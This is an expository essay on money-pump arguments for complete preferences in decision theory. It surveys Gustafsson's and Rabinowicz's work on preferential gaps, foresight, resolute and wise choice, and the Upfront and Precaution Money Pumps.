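# Money-pump arguments for complete preferences: Gustafsson, Rabinowicz and the replies

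## Incomplete preferences and the first money pumps against them

In decision theory, completeness is the principle that a rational agent, given any two options, either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose that someone choosing between an apple and an orange prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to either option would make her prefer it. But people often still have no preference after a small bonus is added to one option, and their preferences then violate completeness. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that such preferences are irrational, because a series of offers could lead an agent who has them to pay for something she could have kept for free.

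Completeness is one of four axioms from which decision theorists derive expected utility theory, the view that a rational agent ranks uncertain prospects by their probability-weighted average utility. The others are transitivity (if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z) and two axioms about lotteries, independence and continuity. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) aims to defend all four with money-pump arguments, and his case for completeness does not rely on the other three.

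### Preferential gaps

The notation X ≿ Y means that the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y. Completeness requires that, for any options X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both. If only X ≿ Y holds, she strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, she is indifferent, written X ∼ Y. If neither holds, she has a preferential gap, written X ∥ Y, and only this case violates completeness.

On these definitions alone, it is hard to see how indifference and a gap differ in practice. Neither gives the agent a reason to take one option over the other. Gustafsson points out that if an agent satisfies expected utility theory, replacing all her indifferences with gaps would make her no more exploitable. The difference appears when one of the options gets slightly better or worse. A souring of an option is a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the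 same; a sweetening is certainly better in one such respect.

Let A be the apple, B the orange, and A− the apple less one dollar. If the agent were indifferent between the apple and the orange, losing the dollar would tip the balance, and she would prefer B to A−. With a gap, she can prefer A to A− and still have no preference between A− and B:

A ≻ A− ∥ B ∥ A

Joseph Raz proposed a similar test in the 1980s as the "mark of incommensurability" between values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* illustrates the idea with Kay, for whom a six-day beach vacation with her children is neither better nor worse than a two-month course in oil painting. If the two were equally good, a seventh day at the beach would make the vacation better than the course, but for Kay it does not.

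Gustafsson stipulates that if any loss at all would close the gap between two options, the agent counts as indifferent between them. He also makes a more substantive assumption, that robustness runs in both directions. If the agent still cannot rank the apple against the orange when a dollar is taken off the apple, then some loss on the orange's side should also leave her unable to rank them. So there is also a B−, the orange less a dollar, which she likes less than B and cannot rank against A.

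### What a money pump is supposed to show

The earliest money-pump example concerns cyclic preferences rather than incomplete ones. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published it in 1955, ten years before the name "money pump" appeared. In Gustafsson's telling, a dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each exchange of contracts. After three exchanges, the candidate has her original contract and has lost $60, and the dean can begin again.

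A money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality generalizes from cases like this one. It is an argument that agents who violate the requirement, but are otherwise rational, would in some possible situation pay for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what offers they would face. The agents must have this knowledge because losing money to someone who knows more than you do is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. The loss can be in anything the agent cares about, not just money.

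Whether the dean succeeds depends on how the candidate approaches a series of choices. A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were her only one. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and uses those predictions to make the earlier ones (a method called backward induction), so she adopts only plans she expects to carry out. A resolute chooser carries out a plan she has adopted even when she would have chosen differently without it. Wlodek Rabinowicz later added "wise choice", in which the chooser looks ahead, and adopting a plan can change her later preferences.

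The dean's pump works only on a myopic candidate. *Money-Pump Arguments* includes a version in which only the last of the three trades costs anything, and a sophisticated candidate can escape it. She predicts that, at the third offer, she would pay to exchange the associate professorship for the full one. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with the full professorship minus the payment, which she likes less than the assistant professorship. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with the assistant professorship without paying anything. Gustafsson has other pumps that do catch sophisticated choosers with circular preferences, but such pumps proved harder to construct for preferential gaps.

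### The Single-Souring Money Pump

Gustafsson traces the simplest pump against gaps to Ruth Chang's introduction to a 1997 collection on incommensurability. The agent starts with the apple, and an exploiter offers her the orange for it. If she refuses, there are no more offers. If she accepts, he offers her the apple back for the orange and one dollar.

Suppose she is myopic and accepts any trade that does not leave her with something she likes less. She does not like the orange less than the apple, so she accepts the first trade. She does not like A− less than the orange either, so she accepts the second. She now has the apple less a dollar, which she likes less than the apple she could have kept, even though neither trade went against her preferences. If her gap also holds between the orange and A−−, the exploiter can offer her the orange again and then trade it for A−−.

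The same pattern can arise without a swindler, as in John Broome's example of Abraham, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Abraham can refuse to set out for the mountain, which saves his son Isaac. Or he can set out, and then at the foot of the mountain either go on to sacrifice Isaac, in submission to God, or turn back. If nobody can determinately weigh submission to God against the life of a son, it seems permissible for Abraham to set out, and permissible for him to turn back once he is there. But if he does both, he damages his son's trust for nothing, and he would have done better to stay home.

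Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, used a money pump to attack the idea that two objects can be "on a par", or belong to the same "clump" of value, in a way that differs from being equally good. His central premise is that value guides choice. An agent may not choose the less valuable of two objects, but may choose either if they are equally valuable. Peterson holds that the agent may also choose either if the objects are on a par or in the same clump. Given this permission and a few further premises, an exploiter can use the agent as a money pump.

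Gustafsson replies that Peterson tacitly assumes myopia. Even if the agent may choose either fruit in a simple choice between an apple and an orange, the first offer is a different choice. If she accepts, she gets the orange and a further decision between B and A−. Because she has a preferential gap between those options, she cannot rule out that she will take A−. An agent who knows all the offers can foresee this. Keeping the apple guarantees her A, while trading it leads either to B, which she does not prefer to A, or to A−, which she likes less. By her own preferences, she has something to lose and nothing to gain from trading, so she should keep the apple. This seems a fair answer to Peterson, because being permitted to choose either of two options does not settle what to do when one of them leads to another choice.

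### Keeping what one has

Even a myopic agent can escape the Single-Souring Money Pump if she trades only for things she strictly prefers. She doesn't strictly prefer the orange to her apple, so she keeps the apple and never gets the second offer.

The economist Michael Mandler has defended this policy as rational and as a good description of how people behave. *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (Mandler 2004) starts from the evidence that people tend to keep what they already have. Behavioural economists usually explain this by letting a person's preferences change with her possessions, in effect treating her as a different agent each time she owns something different. Mandler objects that many properties of preferences then can't be tested empirically, and that no one can judge whether her decisions make her better or worse off. Incomplete preferences offer a simpler explanation. Her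 preferences stay the same and don't rank the apple against the orange, which explains why she keeps whichever one she owns.

The policy does produce odd-looking patterns of choice, which Mandler (2005) examines in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*. An agent who follows it will keep A− when offered B, and keep B when offered A, but she will trade A− for A. Anyone who inferred her preferences from her choices would conclude that she ranks A− over B, B over A, and A over A−, a circle like the one the dean exploited. But the dean could not make money from her. She trades only when the new item is strictly better than the one she has, so no series of trades can bring her back to the apple a dollar poorer.

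Mandler (2025) generalizes the point in *The Rationality of Choice*. Agents can protect themselves from harm by keeping the status quo unless someone offers them an unambiguously better option. If so, several anomalies that behavioural economists have treated as failures of rationality are not irrational, including the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, extends a similar analysis to the sunk cost effect.

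This protection is narrower than it sounds, however. Let A+ be the apple plus a dollar, and suppose the agent cannot rank A+ against the orange either. She again starts with the apple and can trade it for the orange, and then the orange for A+. A myopic agent who trades only for what she strictly prefers will refuse the orange and keep the apple, although two trades would have brought her A+. She is no worse off than when she started, so she avoids the harm that Mandler's policy rules out. But she still ends up with something she likes less than another option she had, as does the agent who pays a dollar to get her apple back.

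An agent who accepts any trade she does not disprefer ends up with A+ in this second case. Each myopic policy therefore succeeds where the other fails, and an agent who does not look ahead cannot tell which one to follow. An agent with foresight can handle both cases by keeping the apple when the orange leads to A− and trading it when the orange leads to A+. In the latter case she may still stop at the orange, but she does not disprefer it to any other available option.

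### Pumps that catch but do not compel

Both of these cases depend on the agent not looking ahead, but a pump that Gustafsson calls the Dual-Souring Money Pump, and credits to Hammond's *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988), doesn't depend on this. The agent first chooses between two branches. One leads to a choice between A− and B, and the other to a choice between B− and A.

If she takes the branch with A− and B, she has a gap between these options, so it is not irrational for her to pick A− and pay a dollar for an apple that was free on the other branch. The other branch has the same problem, because she also has a gap between B− and A. It is not irrational for her to pick B− there and pay a dollar for an orange that was free on the first branch. Knowing this in advance does not help her choose a branch. In Chang's pump she could avoid a loss by keeping the apple, but here each branch exposes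 her to a loss that she could have avoided on the other.

Gustafsson's verdict on the second choice relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a given point depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Once the agent is on the branch with A− and B, the free apple is no longer available, so it no longer counts against taking A−.

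Hammond's case shows that gaps can lead even a foresighted agent into a bad result, but not that they must. If she tossed a fair coin at every choice, she would end up a dollar short half of the time and otherwise leave with an apple or an orange and all her money. She could also follow a rule of always taking whichever fruit costs nothing. Since she has a gap at each of the later choices, she would never act against a preference by following it.

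In a 2010 paper, Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza distinguished forcing from non-forcing money pumps. A pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploitation at every step, and non-forcing if rationality always permits her to go along but at some step does not require it. For a myopic candidate, the dean's scheme is forcing, because she strictly prefers each new contract to the one she holds. The pumps against preferential gaps are non-forcing, because each includes a choice between options that the agent cannot rank, and her preferences don't require her to choose the one that costs her money.

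Gustafsson grants that a non-forcing pump may still be a problem for the agent, who can lose a dollar without doing anything irrational at the moment of choice. But it is a poor way to make money. In Chang's pump, the exploiter has to trade an orange for the agent's apple before he can earn anything. If the agent then keeps the orange, the trade need not have benefited the exploiter, and it was not against the agent's interests.

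## Rabinowicz on foresight, plans and exploitation, 1995 to 2020

The pumps against preferential gaps do not force an agent who looks ahead to accept a loss, but philosophers disagree about what looking ahead involves. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen held that resolute agents, who stick to their plans, do better than sophisticated agents, who plan around the choices they expect to make. In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz argued that foresight and resolve need not conflict.

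The dispute was mainly about the independence axiom, not completeness. Under independence, an agent prefers one option to another exactly when she also prefers a lottery that might give her the first to an otherwise identical lottery that might give her the second. The economist Maurice Allais described preferences that violate this axiom. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Someone with this preference may still prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But a 10% chance of $5 million is the same as an 11% chance of the gamble, so independence requires her to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million.

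Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, uses an example of McClennen's to show how such preferences cause trouble. An event has an 11% chance of occurring. If the agent waits and the event occurs, she can choose between the sure million and the gamble. If it does not occur, she gets nothing. She can instead settle for the million in advance. She then gets the million only if the event occurs, but receives a $10 bonus either way.

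Waiting and then gambling would give her a 10% chance of $5 million, the prospect she likes best. So she waits, intending to gamble. But if the event occurs, she faces a choice between a sure million and the gamble, and she prefers the million. Whether or not the event occurs, she ends up with $10 less than if she had settled in advance.

A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the bonus. Now suppose there is no bonus, but she can pay $10 to lock in the gamble beforehand. She will pay, because she knows she would otherwise take the million. She has then paid to give up a later choice, though she could have had the same gamble for free by waiting and choosing it. She can reply that the free plan was never open to her, because she would not have carried it out. A resolute agent would carry out that plan and keep the $10.

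### Wise choice

Two assumptions create the conflict. Under Separability of Preferences, an agent's preferences at a given point in a decision tree do not depend on the parts she has left behind, including any plan she made there. (Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability is similar but concerns which choices are rational, not what the agent prefers.) Under Reduction to Normal Form, a plan is acceptable in a series of choices exactly when it would be acceptable if she could choose it once and have a robot carry it out.

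An agent who satisfies both Separability and Reduction to Normal Form will adopt the plan to gamble, because it has the best prospect, and then abandon it, because her plan does not affect her later preferences. Sophisticated choosers avoid this by rejecting Reduction to Normal Form, and resolute choosers by rejecting Separability. Rabinowicz rejects both as general requirements and calls the resulting approach wise choice. He restated the proposal in 1997.

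A wise agent starts by listing the plans that the decision tree allows. For each one, she asks whether she would carry it out if she adopted it, taking into account how adopting it would affect her later preferences. She sets aside the plans she would abandon and adopts the best of the rest.

What she should do therefore depends on whether adopting the plan to gamble would make her prefer the gamble when the time comes. If it would, the plan is feasible, and she can wait without paying. If she knows that her resolve would fail, she should pay the $10. Resolve gives a wise agent more plans to choose from, but she can choose wisely without it. She has to predict her later choices but, unlike a sophisticated agent, doesn't have to expect them to be rational.

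In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz argues that a resolute agent can still depart from her plan at every later choice. This answers the possible objection that an agent who can bind herself to a plan has an extra option at the start, and so no longer faces the original problem. It is less clear what keeps a resolute agent from departing from her plan. McClennen says in his book that her commitment changes her later evaluations. In 1997 he offered two further explanations, but admitted that he had not found an account that fully satisfied him.

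### Keeping to a plan one has no preference against

The work on wise choice bears on incomplete preferences through the 1995 paper's treatment of ties. Backward induction requires the agent to predict her later choices, but she cannot do this from her preferences when two later options are equally good. Rabinowicz suggests that she can expect to follow a plan she has begun as long as its moves are no worse than the alternatives. She can then consider the problem once for each way of resolving the tie.

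He was writing about indifference, but the idea also applies to preferential gaps. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the agent can trade her apple for an orange, and then the orange for the apple less a dollar (A−). Suppose she plans to take the orange and keep it. At the second offer, she does not prefer A− to the orange, so she has no preference against keeping to her plan. If she can expect to keep to it, she can rule out ending up with A−. She could also carry out a plan to trade twice, but she has no reason to adopt it, because she prefers the apple she already has to A−.

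This means a foresighted agent no longer has to keep the apple. If she can count on herself to follow her plan, trading is as safe as keeping the apple, and her preferences permit either. In Hammond's Dual-Souring Money Pump, she can likewise count on herself to take the free fruit.

Gustafsson later named this policy the Conservative Approach and argued that rationality does not require it. But he notes that Rabinowicz mainly stresses that it is rational for an agent to expect herself to follow the policy. This weaker claim is enough to make the orange plan feasible, if the agent's expectation is correct.

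### The exchange with Seidenfeld

Rabinowicz needed an account of ties to answer the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. In 1988, Seidenfeld argued that sophisticated agents who violate independence are incoherent, because replacing a later option in a plan with one they like equally well can change whether they find the plan acceptable. McClennen objected that anyone who rejects independence would also reject the demand that such replacements make no difference. Seidenfeld then tried to prove the demand from two other principles, backward induction and a fixed preference ordering over plans.

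Rabinowicz replies with an example. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the gamble from Allais's case and a sum of cash, perhaps $600,000 or $700,000. She can walk away with nothing, or take an 11% chance of getting to choose between the gamble and the cash. Because she likes the two options equally, Seidenfeld's proof requires that the plan to take the gamble and the plan to take the cash both be acceptable at the start. But the plan to gamble gives her a 10% chance of $5 million, which she prefers to an 11% chance of the cash. If she can count on following her plan, only the plan to gamble is acceptable. If she would choose at random when the time came, she cannot count on carrying out either plan, so neither is feasible.

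We can rescue the proof's first step by judging each plan by what would probably happen if the agent started on it. If she would choose at random, both plans give her a 5% chance of $5 million and a 5.5% chance of the cash, so both are acceptable. But the value of a plan then depends on what else is available. If the gamble were removed, the plan to take the cash would give her an 11% chance of the cash and no chance of the $5 million. The agent therefore lacks the fixed ordering of plans that the rest of the proof needs.

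The argument continued in the journal *Theory and Decision*. In *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, Seidenfeld (2000) used tie-breaking rules to argue that the agent's indifference cannot be stable. If she has preferences like these and uses backward induction, her preference between the two options must change at certain choice points. His proof was meant only for agents whose preferences stay the same. In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Rabinowicz (2000) tried to answer the objection by clarifying what stability requires.

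Seidenfeld (2000), in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts*, replied with a new construction involving two "called-off" acts, which take effect only if some chance event occurs. If her preferences are stable, an agent who violates independence must find both acts acceptable in the same series of choices, even though she strictly prefers one to the other.

Seidenfeld's results concern agents who violate independence, so they leave open whether an agent with a preferential gap can count on a tie-breaking rule. But gaps do make such rules harder to distinguish from preferences. If an agent is indifferent between an apple and an orange and always takes the apple, adding a dollar to the orange will make her switch, which shows that the rule was only breaking a tie. If she has a gap instead, she can still follow the rule and take the apple after the dollar is added, so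 for small sums she behaves like someone who prefers apples.

### A pump that works despite foresight

In 1995, Rabinowicz still agreed with McClennen that foresight protects agents with cyclic preferences from money pumps. In the autumn of 1997 he discovered a pump that foresight does not stop, which he published in *Money Pump with Foresight*. It uses a persistent exploiter, who repeats an offer at the next stage if the agent refuses it.

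The dean's contracts can illustrate how it works. The candidate starts with the full professorship and will receive exactly three offers. Each time she accepts, she pays $20 and moves to the next contract in her cycle. What she ends up with depends only on how many offers she accepts:

| Offers accepted | Final contract |
|---|---|
| 0 | Full professorship |
| 1 | Assistant professorship, less $20 |
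| 2 | Associate professorship, less $40 |
| 3 | Full professorship, less $60 |

She prefers each row to the one above it, but she also prefers the top row to the bottom one. At the last stage she will accept whatever the dean offers, because one more trade gives her a contract she prefers. At the second stage she knows this, so she is choosing between one further trade and two, and she again prefers the extra trade. At the first stage she foresees that she will accept both later offers whatever she does now, so she is choosing between two trades in total and three, and she prefers three. She therefore accepts every offer and loses $60.

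The agent cannot stop the trading by refusing, as she could in the dean's original scheme. Rabinowicz proves that the pump works for any number of stages and any length of cycle, as long as the payments never reverse her preference for the next contract.

A resolute candidate could decide to accept two offers and refuse the third. But to form that plan, she must be able to choose rationally among all four rows, each of which is worse than some other row. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can make such a choice and vicious if she cannot. An agent with a vicious cycle has no acceptable plan to stick to. The pump works against sophisticated agents with either kind of cycle, because they only compare two outcomes at a time.

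### Whether exploitation proves irrationality

Although he found this pump, Rabinowicz denies that it shows cyclic preferences to be irrational. Whether an attitude is rational depends on its grounds as well as its consequences, and a cycle can have natural grounds. In an example from Schumm, someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. She cannot tell similar shades apart. The second box has a noticeably nicer blue than the first, the third has a nicer green than the second, and the first has a nicer red than the third. If she sees no other differences within each pair, she prefers the second box to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

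He compares such preferences with violations of the Reflection principle. Reflection says that if an agent supposes that she will later give a hypothesis some probability, she should give it that same probability now, on that supposition. But someone who expects to be brainwashed into excessive scepticism has good grounds to violate it. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that she will later give the hypothesis a probability of 1/2, and that in that case its probability is really 3/4. A bookmaker can exploit her with three bets:

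- For $1, she buys a bet that pays $5 if her later probability is 1/2.
- For $15, she buys a bet that pays $20 if the hypothesis is true, with a full refund if her later probability is not 1/2.
- If her later probability is 1/2, the bookmaker pays her $10 for a promise to pay him $20 if the hypothesis is true.

Each bet is fair by her own probabilities when he offers it. If her later probability is 1/2, she gains $4 on the first bet but loses $5 on the other two, which cancel out except that she paid $15 and got back only $10. She therefore loses $1 overall. If her later probability is not 1/2, she gets her refund on the second bet but loses the $1 she paid for the first.

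Foresight would protect her if refusing the early bets prevented the last offer, but a persistent bookmaker will make that offer anyway, and she knows that she will then accept it. Refusing the early bets gains her nothing, so a small bonus on each is enough to make her take them. If her distrust of her later self is well-grounded, she is exploitable without being irrational. Rabinowicz suggests that the same may be true of someone with cyclic preferences.

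Rabinowicz anticipates the objection that rationality may require an agent with cyclic preferences to be resolute, since she could then avoid the loss and does not expect her judgment to deteriorate. He replies that rationality applies to single actions, each of which depends on the agent's beliefs and values when she acts. The ability to control one's later choices is desirable, but people have it to different degrees, and lacking it does not make any particular choice irrational.

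A married couple with shared property can be exploited in the same way. Suppose the wife prefers an orange to an apple and an apple to a pear, while the husband prefers a pear to an orange. An exploiter can trade the wife an orange for their apple, trade the husband a pear for the orange, and then trade the wife an apple for the pear, charging for each exchange. Neither has cyclic preferences or acts irrationally. Rabinowicz thinks an agent who cannot control her later choices is in much the same position as this couple.

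The couple, however, disagree about the fruit. Gustafsson, responding to a similar comparison by Brian Hedden, points out that an agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout, so one would expect her earlier and later selves to be able to avoid a loss that they all want to avoid. He can also accept that each of her choices is rational given her preferences, since his argument is directed at the preferences themselves. This leaves Rabinowicz's point about grounds. If the ornaments give someone good reason for a cycle, it takes a further argument to show that the risk of exploitation outweighs that reason. (In 2012, Rabinowicz gave a related example with preferential gaps, in which two permissible trades make up an irrational sequence.)

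### The Upfront Money Pump

The pump with repeated offers also has a technical weakness. Its backward induction assumes that a candidate who refuses the first offer should trust herself to choose rationally at the next two stages. But if accepting every offer is the only rational course, she has already acted irrationally by refusing, so it is unclear why she should trust herself later. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this problem with the Upfront Money Pump in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020).

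The candidate again starts with the full professorship, but this time the dealings end as soon as she accepts an offer. The dean first offers to let her pay $20 to keep her contract. If she refuses, he offers her the associate professorship in exchange for the full professorship. If she refuses that too, he offers her the assistant professorship. If she refuses all three, she keeps the full professorship for free.

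At the third offer, she would take the assistant professorship, because she prefers it to the full one. At the second, she therefore chooses between the associate professorship and ending up with the assistant one, and she prefers the associate. So at the first offer she can pay $20 and remain a full professor, or refuse and become an associate professor. She prefers to pay, so she loses $20 and keeps the contract she already had.

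This reasoning does not require her to trust her own rationality after an irrational choice. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. She would then still trust her rationality at the second. If refusing the second offer were rational too, she would go on to take the assistant professorship, which she likes less than the associate professorship she had just refused. So refusing the second offer is irrational, and she would accept it. Refusing the first offer then leads to the associate professorship, which she likes less than paying $20 to stay a full professor, so refusing the first offer is irrational after all.

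If the candidate will always pay one cent more for the next contract up in her cycle, a longer series of offers can make her pay over a million dollars at the start. Rabinowicz had previously maintained that an exploiter needed the stronger assumption about self-trust, but the new pump works without it. The paper leaves open whether being exploitable proves that a person is irrational.

Every step of the pump depends on a strict preference, and the three preferences together form the cycle. A preferential gap does not provide them. Suppose an agent with an apple can pay a dollar to keep it. If she refuses, she can either trade it for an orange or keep it for free. She has a gap between the apple and the orange, so she might choose either. She prefers the apple to the apple less a dollar (A−), and she does not prefer A− to the orange. Refusing to pay therefore cannot leave her with anything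 she likes less than A−, and it might leave her with something she likes more. To make her pay, the exploiter would have to arrange the later offers so that refusing put her at risk of something worse than A−.

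## Gustafsson's 2022 argument that rational preferences are complete

Suppose an agent in the Single-Souring Money Pump trades her apple for an orange, and then the orange for the apple less a dollar (A−). In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) held that the second trade is not irrational but makes the first one irrational. If she keeps the orange instead, neither choice is irrational.

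By 2022 Gustafsson had rejected this view, because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on what happens afterwards. Suppose two agents with the same beliefs and preferences each trade an apple for an orange on Monday. On Tuesday, one keeps the orange and the other pays to get her apple back. On the earlier view, only the second agent was irrational on Monday, although the two did not differ that day. Gustafsson now thinks that both should have kept the apple. This verdict lets him force a foresighted agent to pay, which the earlier money pumps against preferential gaps could not do.

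### Why the agent should keep the apple

The general rule, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, covers an agent who knows what choices she faces and can either take an option X or move on to a choice between a souring of X and another option Y. She must take X if she prefers X to its souring and does not prefer Y to that souring. Here X is the apple, its souring is A−, and Y is the orange.

Gustafsson derives the rule from four premises:

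- **Decision-Tree Separability:** only what the agent can still reach matters.
- **The Irrationality of Single Sourings:** if an agent knows what choices she faces, it is irrational to pass up X and then take a souring of X that she likes less.
- **Future-Choice Independence:** whether her present choice, beliefs and preferences are rational does not depend on what she will in fact choose later. (It can depend on what she expects to choose.)
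- **Rational Decomposition:** if a series of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.

Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that the agent trades her apple for the orange without violating any requirement of rationality. Then her beliefs and preferences are not irrational. Now consider what would be true if she went on to take A−, whether or not she does.

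Her beliefs and preferences when she made each choice would be the same, and by Future-Choice Independence they would still not be irrational. But she would have passed up the apple and ended up with the apple less a dollar, which the Irrationality of Single Sourings forbids. By Rational Decomposition, one of her two choices must be irrational.

The second choice cannot be the irrational one. By then she can no longer get the free apple, so under Decision-Tree Separability only the orange and A− matter, and she does not prefer the orange to A−. The first choice must therefore be irrational. By Future-Choice Independence, its rationality does not depend on what she does next, so trading the apple is irrational even if she ends up keeping the orange, which contradicts the supposition.

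An agent who ends up with A− has reason to regret the same choice, because at the first step she gave up a free apple, which she prefers to A−. She also gave up an orange at the second step, but she does not prefer it to A−.

Someone might still argue that the second choice is irrational. If the agent assumes that she was rational to trade the apple, she should keep the orange, because taking A− would turn the trade into a mistake. Game theorists use a similar method, forward induction, to interpret other players' past moves. Gustafsson objects that those moves matter because they help to predict what the players will do next. An agent making her last choice has nothing left to predict, and the apple she gave up is a sunk cost.

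### An agent who knows what she will pick

The rule seems too strict for an agent who can predict her own choices. Suppose she always takes the free fruit when she has no preference, and she is certain that she will do so this time. Trading the apple will then get her an orange, which she likes no less than the apple, so she seems to have nothing to guard against.

Gustafsson replies that the derivation assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs, so its premises should be just as plausible when she is certain she will follow a tie-breaking rule. He suspects the objection gets its appeal from a different claim, that an agent with this certainty would be irrational to break the rule. That claim would block the derivation, because the second choice could then be the irrational one. But it conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, since it could require two agents with the same preferences and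 the same remaining options to choose differently because of what they had earlier expected to do.

The derivation therefore has to cover an agent who is sure that she will keep the orange and then takes A− after all. Such an agent also comes up in a dispute about Rational Decomposition. Gustafsson defends that principle by asking how a series of choices could be irrational if no belief, preference or choice in it was. An agent can only make one choice at a time, so a requirement that she doesn't violate at any moment could not stop her from completing the series. If the last choice is wrong because it completes the series, then that choice is itself irrational, which is consistent with the principle.

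Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample in *Value Relations Revisited* (2012). Suppose an agent with a gap is undecided between two complete rankings, and prefers one option to another only when both rankings agree:

| | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Orange | Apple |
| Middle | Apple | Apple less a dollar |
| Worst | Apple less a dollar | Orange |

The first ranking supports trading the apple for the orange, and the second supports trading the orange for the apple less a dollar. Each trade therefore seems permissible. But both rankings put the apple above the apple less a dollar, so making both trades is irrational.

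Gustafsson objects that the agent in this example is myopic, since she judges the first trade without considering the second. Rabinowicz suggested to him that the agent could instead be wrongly confident that she would keep the orange. Gustafsson answers that his original argument also applies to the amended example, because the irrationality of the series still does not guide her away from it at any moment.

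This is a reasonable defence of Rational Decomposition, but it leaves the Irrationality of Single Sourings open to objection. If the agent had good evidence that she would keep the orange, it seems more natural to say that she predicted wrongly than that she was irrational. Her two choices together cost her a dollar, but they need not violate any requirement of rationality. Gustafsson's premise implies that they do violate one whenever the agent knows what options she will have, however good her grounds for expecting to choose well. An opponent can reject the premise for agents who can predict their choices and still accept it for everyone else.

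Gustafsson also gives a second argument for the same verdict, which he considers slightly less conclusive. Suppose one option could lead, through choices that are not irrational, to something the agent likes less than a possible result of another option, but not vice versa. Precautionary backward induction then forbids choosing the first option over the second. Gustafsson's reply to Peterson, that she has something to lose by trading the apple and nothing to gain, rests on this principle. But this argument, too, is less convincing if she knows that she will not take A−.

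### The Precaution Money Pump

Precaution protects the agent from the Single-Souring Money Pump, but an exploiter can take advantage of it. In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent starts with the apple and knows that she will receive up to four offers. The offers stop once she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple, less $1 (A−) | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Apple, less $2 (A−−) | She gets offer 3 |
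| 3 | Orange (B) | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Orange, less $1 (B−) | She keeps the apple for free (A) |

She neither prefers one of the apple and the orange to the other nor is indifferent between them, and losses of this size do not change that. Her best choice at the first offer depends on what she would do later, so she considers her last choice first and works backwards.

At offer 4, she chooses between the free apple and the orange less a dollar. She has no preference between them, so she might take either.

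At offer 3, she can have the orange for free. If she refuses, she will have to choose between the apple and the orange less a dollar. She prefers the orange to the orange less a dollar, and she does not prefer the apple to the orange less a dollar. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution therefore requires her to take the orange.

At offer 2, she can pay $2 to keep the apple, or refuse and later take the orange. She also has a preferential gap between these outcomes, so she might do either.

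At offer 1, she can pay $1 to keep the apple. If she refuses, she might pay $2 for it at the next offer, or she might end up with the orange, which she does not prefer to the apple minus $2. Precaution again requires her to take the sure option, so she pays the dollar.

She could have kept the apple for free by refusing all four offers, but turning down the orange at offer 3 would violate precaution. She could also have refused twice and taken the orange, but she cannot rule out that she would pay $2 at the second offer. Unlike in the earlier pumps against gaps, the exploiter takes no risk, since he collects a dollar at the first step and gives up nothing for it.

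If the agent were indifferent between the apple and the orange, the scheme would fail. She would prefer the apple to the orange less a dollar, so she would keep the apple at offer 4. She could then refuse to pay at the first two offers, knowing she would end up with one of the fruits for free.

Gustafsson can make the loss large by adding more offers at the beginning, provided the agent's preferences are robust to small differences in money. The agent then has to choose between paying a large sum to be left alone and facing a long run of these pumps, in which the payments gradually get smaller.

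### Losses on both sides

The pump works only if the gap remains after a loss on either fruit. The agent must be unable to rank the apple less $2 against the orange at offer 2, and unable to rank the orange less $1 against the apple at offer 4. If any loss on the orange made her prefer the apple, she would keep the apple at offer 4, and she could refuse the orange at offer 3 without risk. She would then have no reason to pay at the start.

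This is why Gustafsson assumes that gaps are robust in both directions, a principle he calls Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity. He reasons that a gap involves some kind of perplexity about how two options compare. If the perplexity is great enough to remain when one option is made slightly worse, it should also remain when the other is made slightly worse instead.

The two losses need not be equal, which makes the assumption easier to accept. Suppose the agent is undecided between a ranking that puts the apple $3 ahead of the orange and one that puts the orange ten cents ahead of the apple. She can lose almost $3 on the apple without coming to prefer the orange, but she can lose less than ten cents on the orange without coming to prefer the apple. An exploiter can still build the pump by charging five cents for the orange at offer 4.

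Even if the agent cares only about whole coins, so that no loss is small enough, the exploiter can give her a small chance of losing a coin. He then makes money only some of the time, but he still risks nothing.

A harder case is an option that cannot get slightly worse. For example, someone might have a preferential gap between existing and never having existed, but there is no slightly worse way of never having existed. Gustafsson excludes such cases by limiting the assumption, and expected utility theory, to prospects whose outcomes could result from a decision the agent might face.

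### Staying rational after a mistake

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the Upfront Money Pump so that the agent need not trust herself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. Every choice that backward induction recommends in it ends the dealings. This is not true of the Precaution Money Pump, where refusing offer 2 is not irrational by the reasoning above but leads to another offer.

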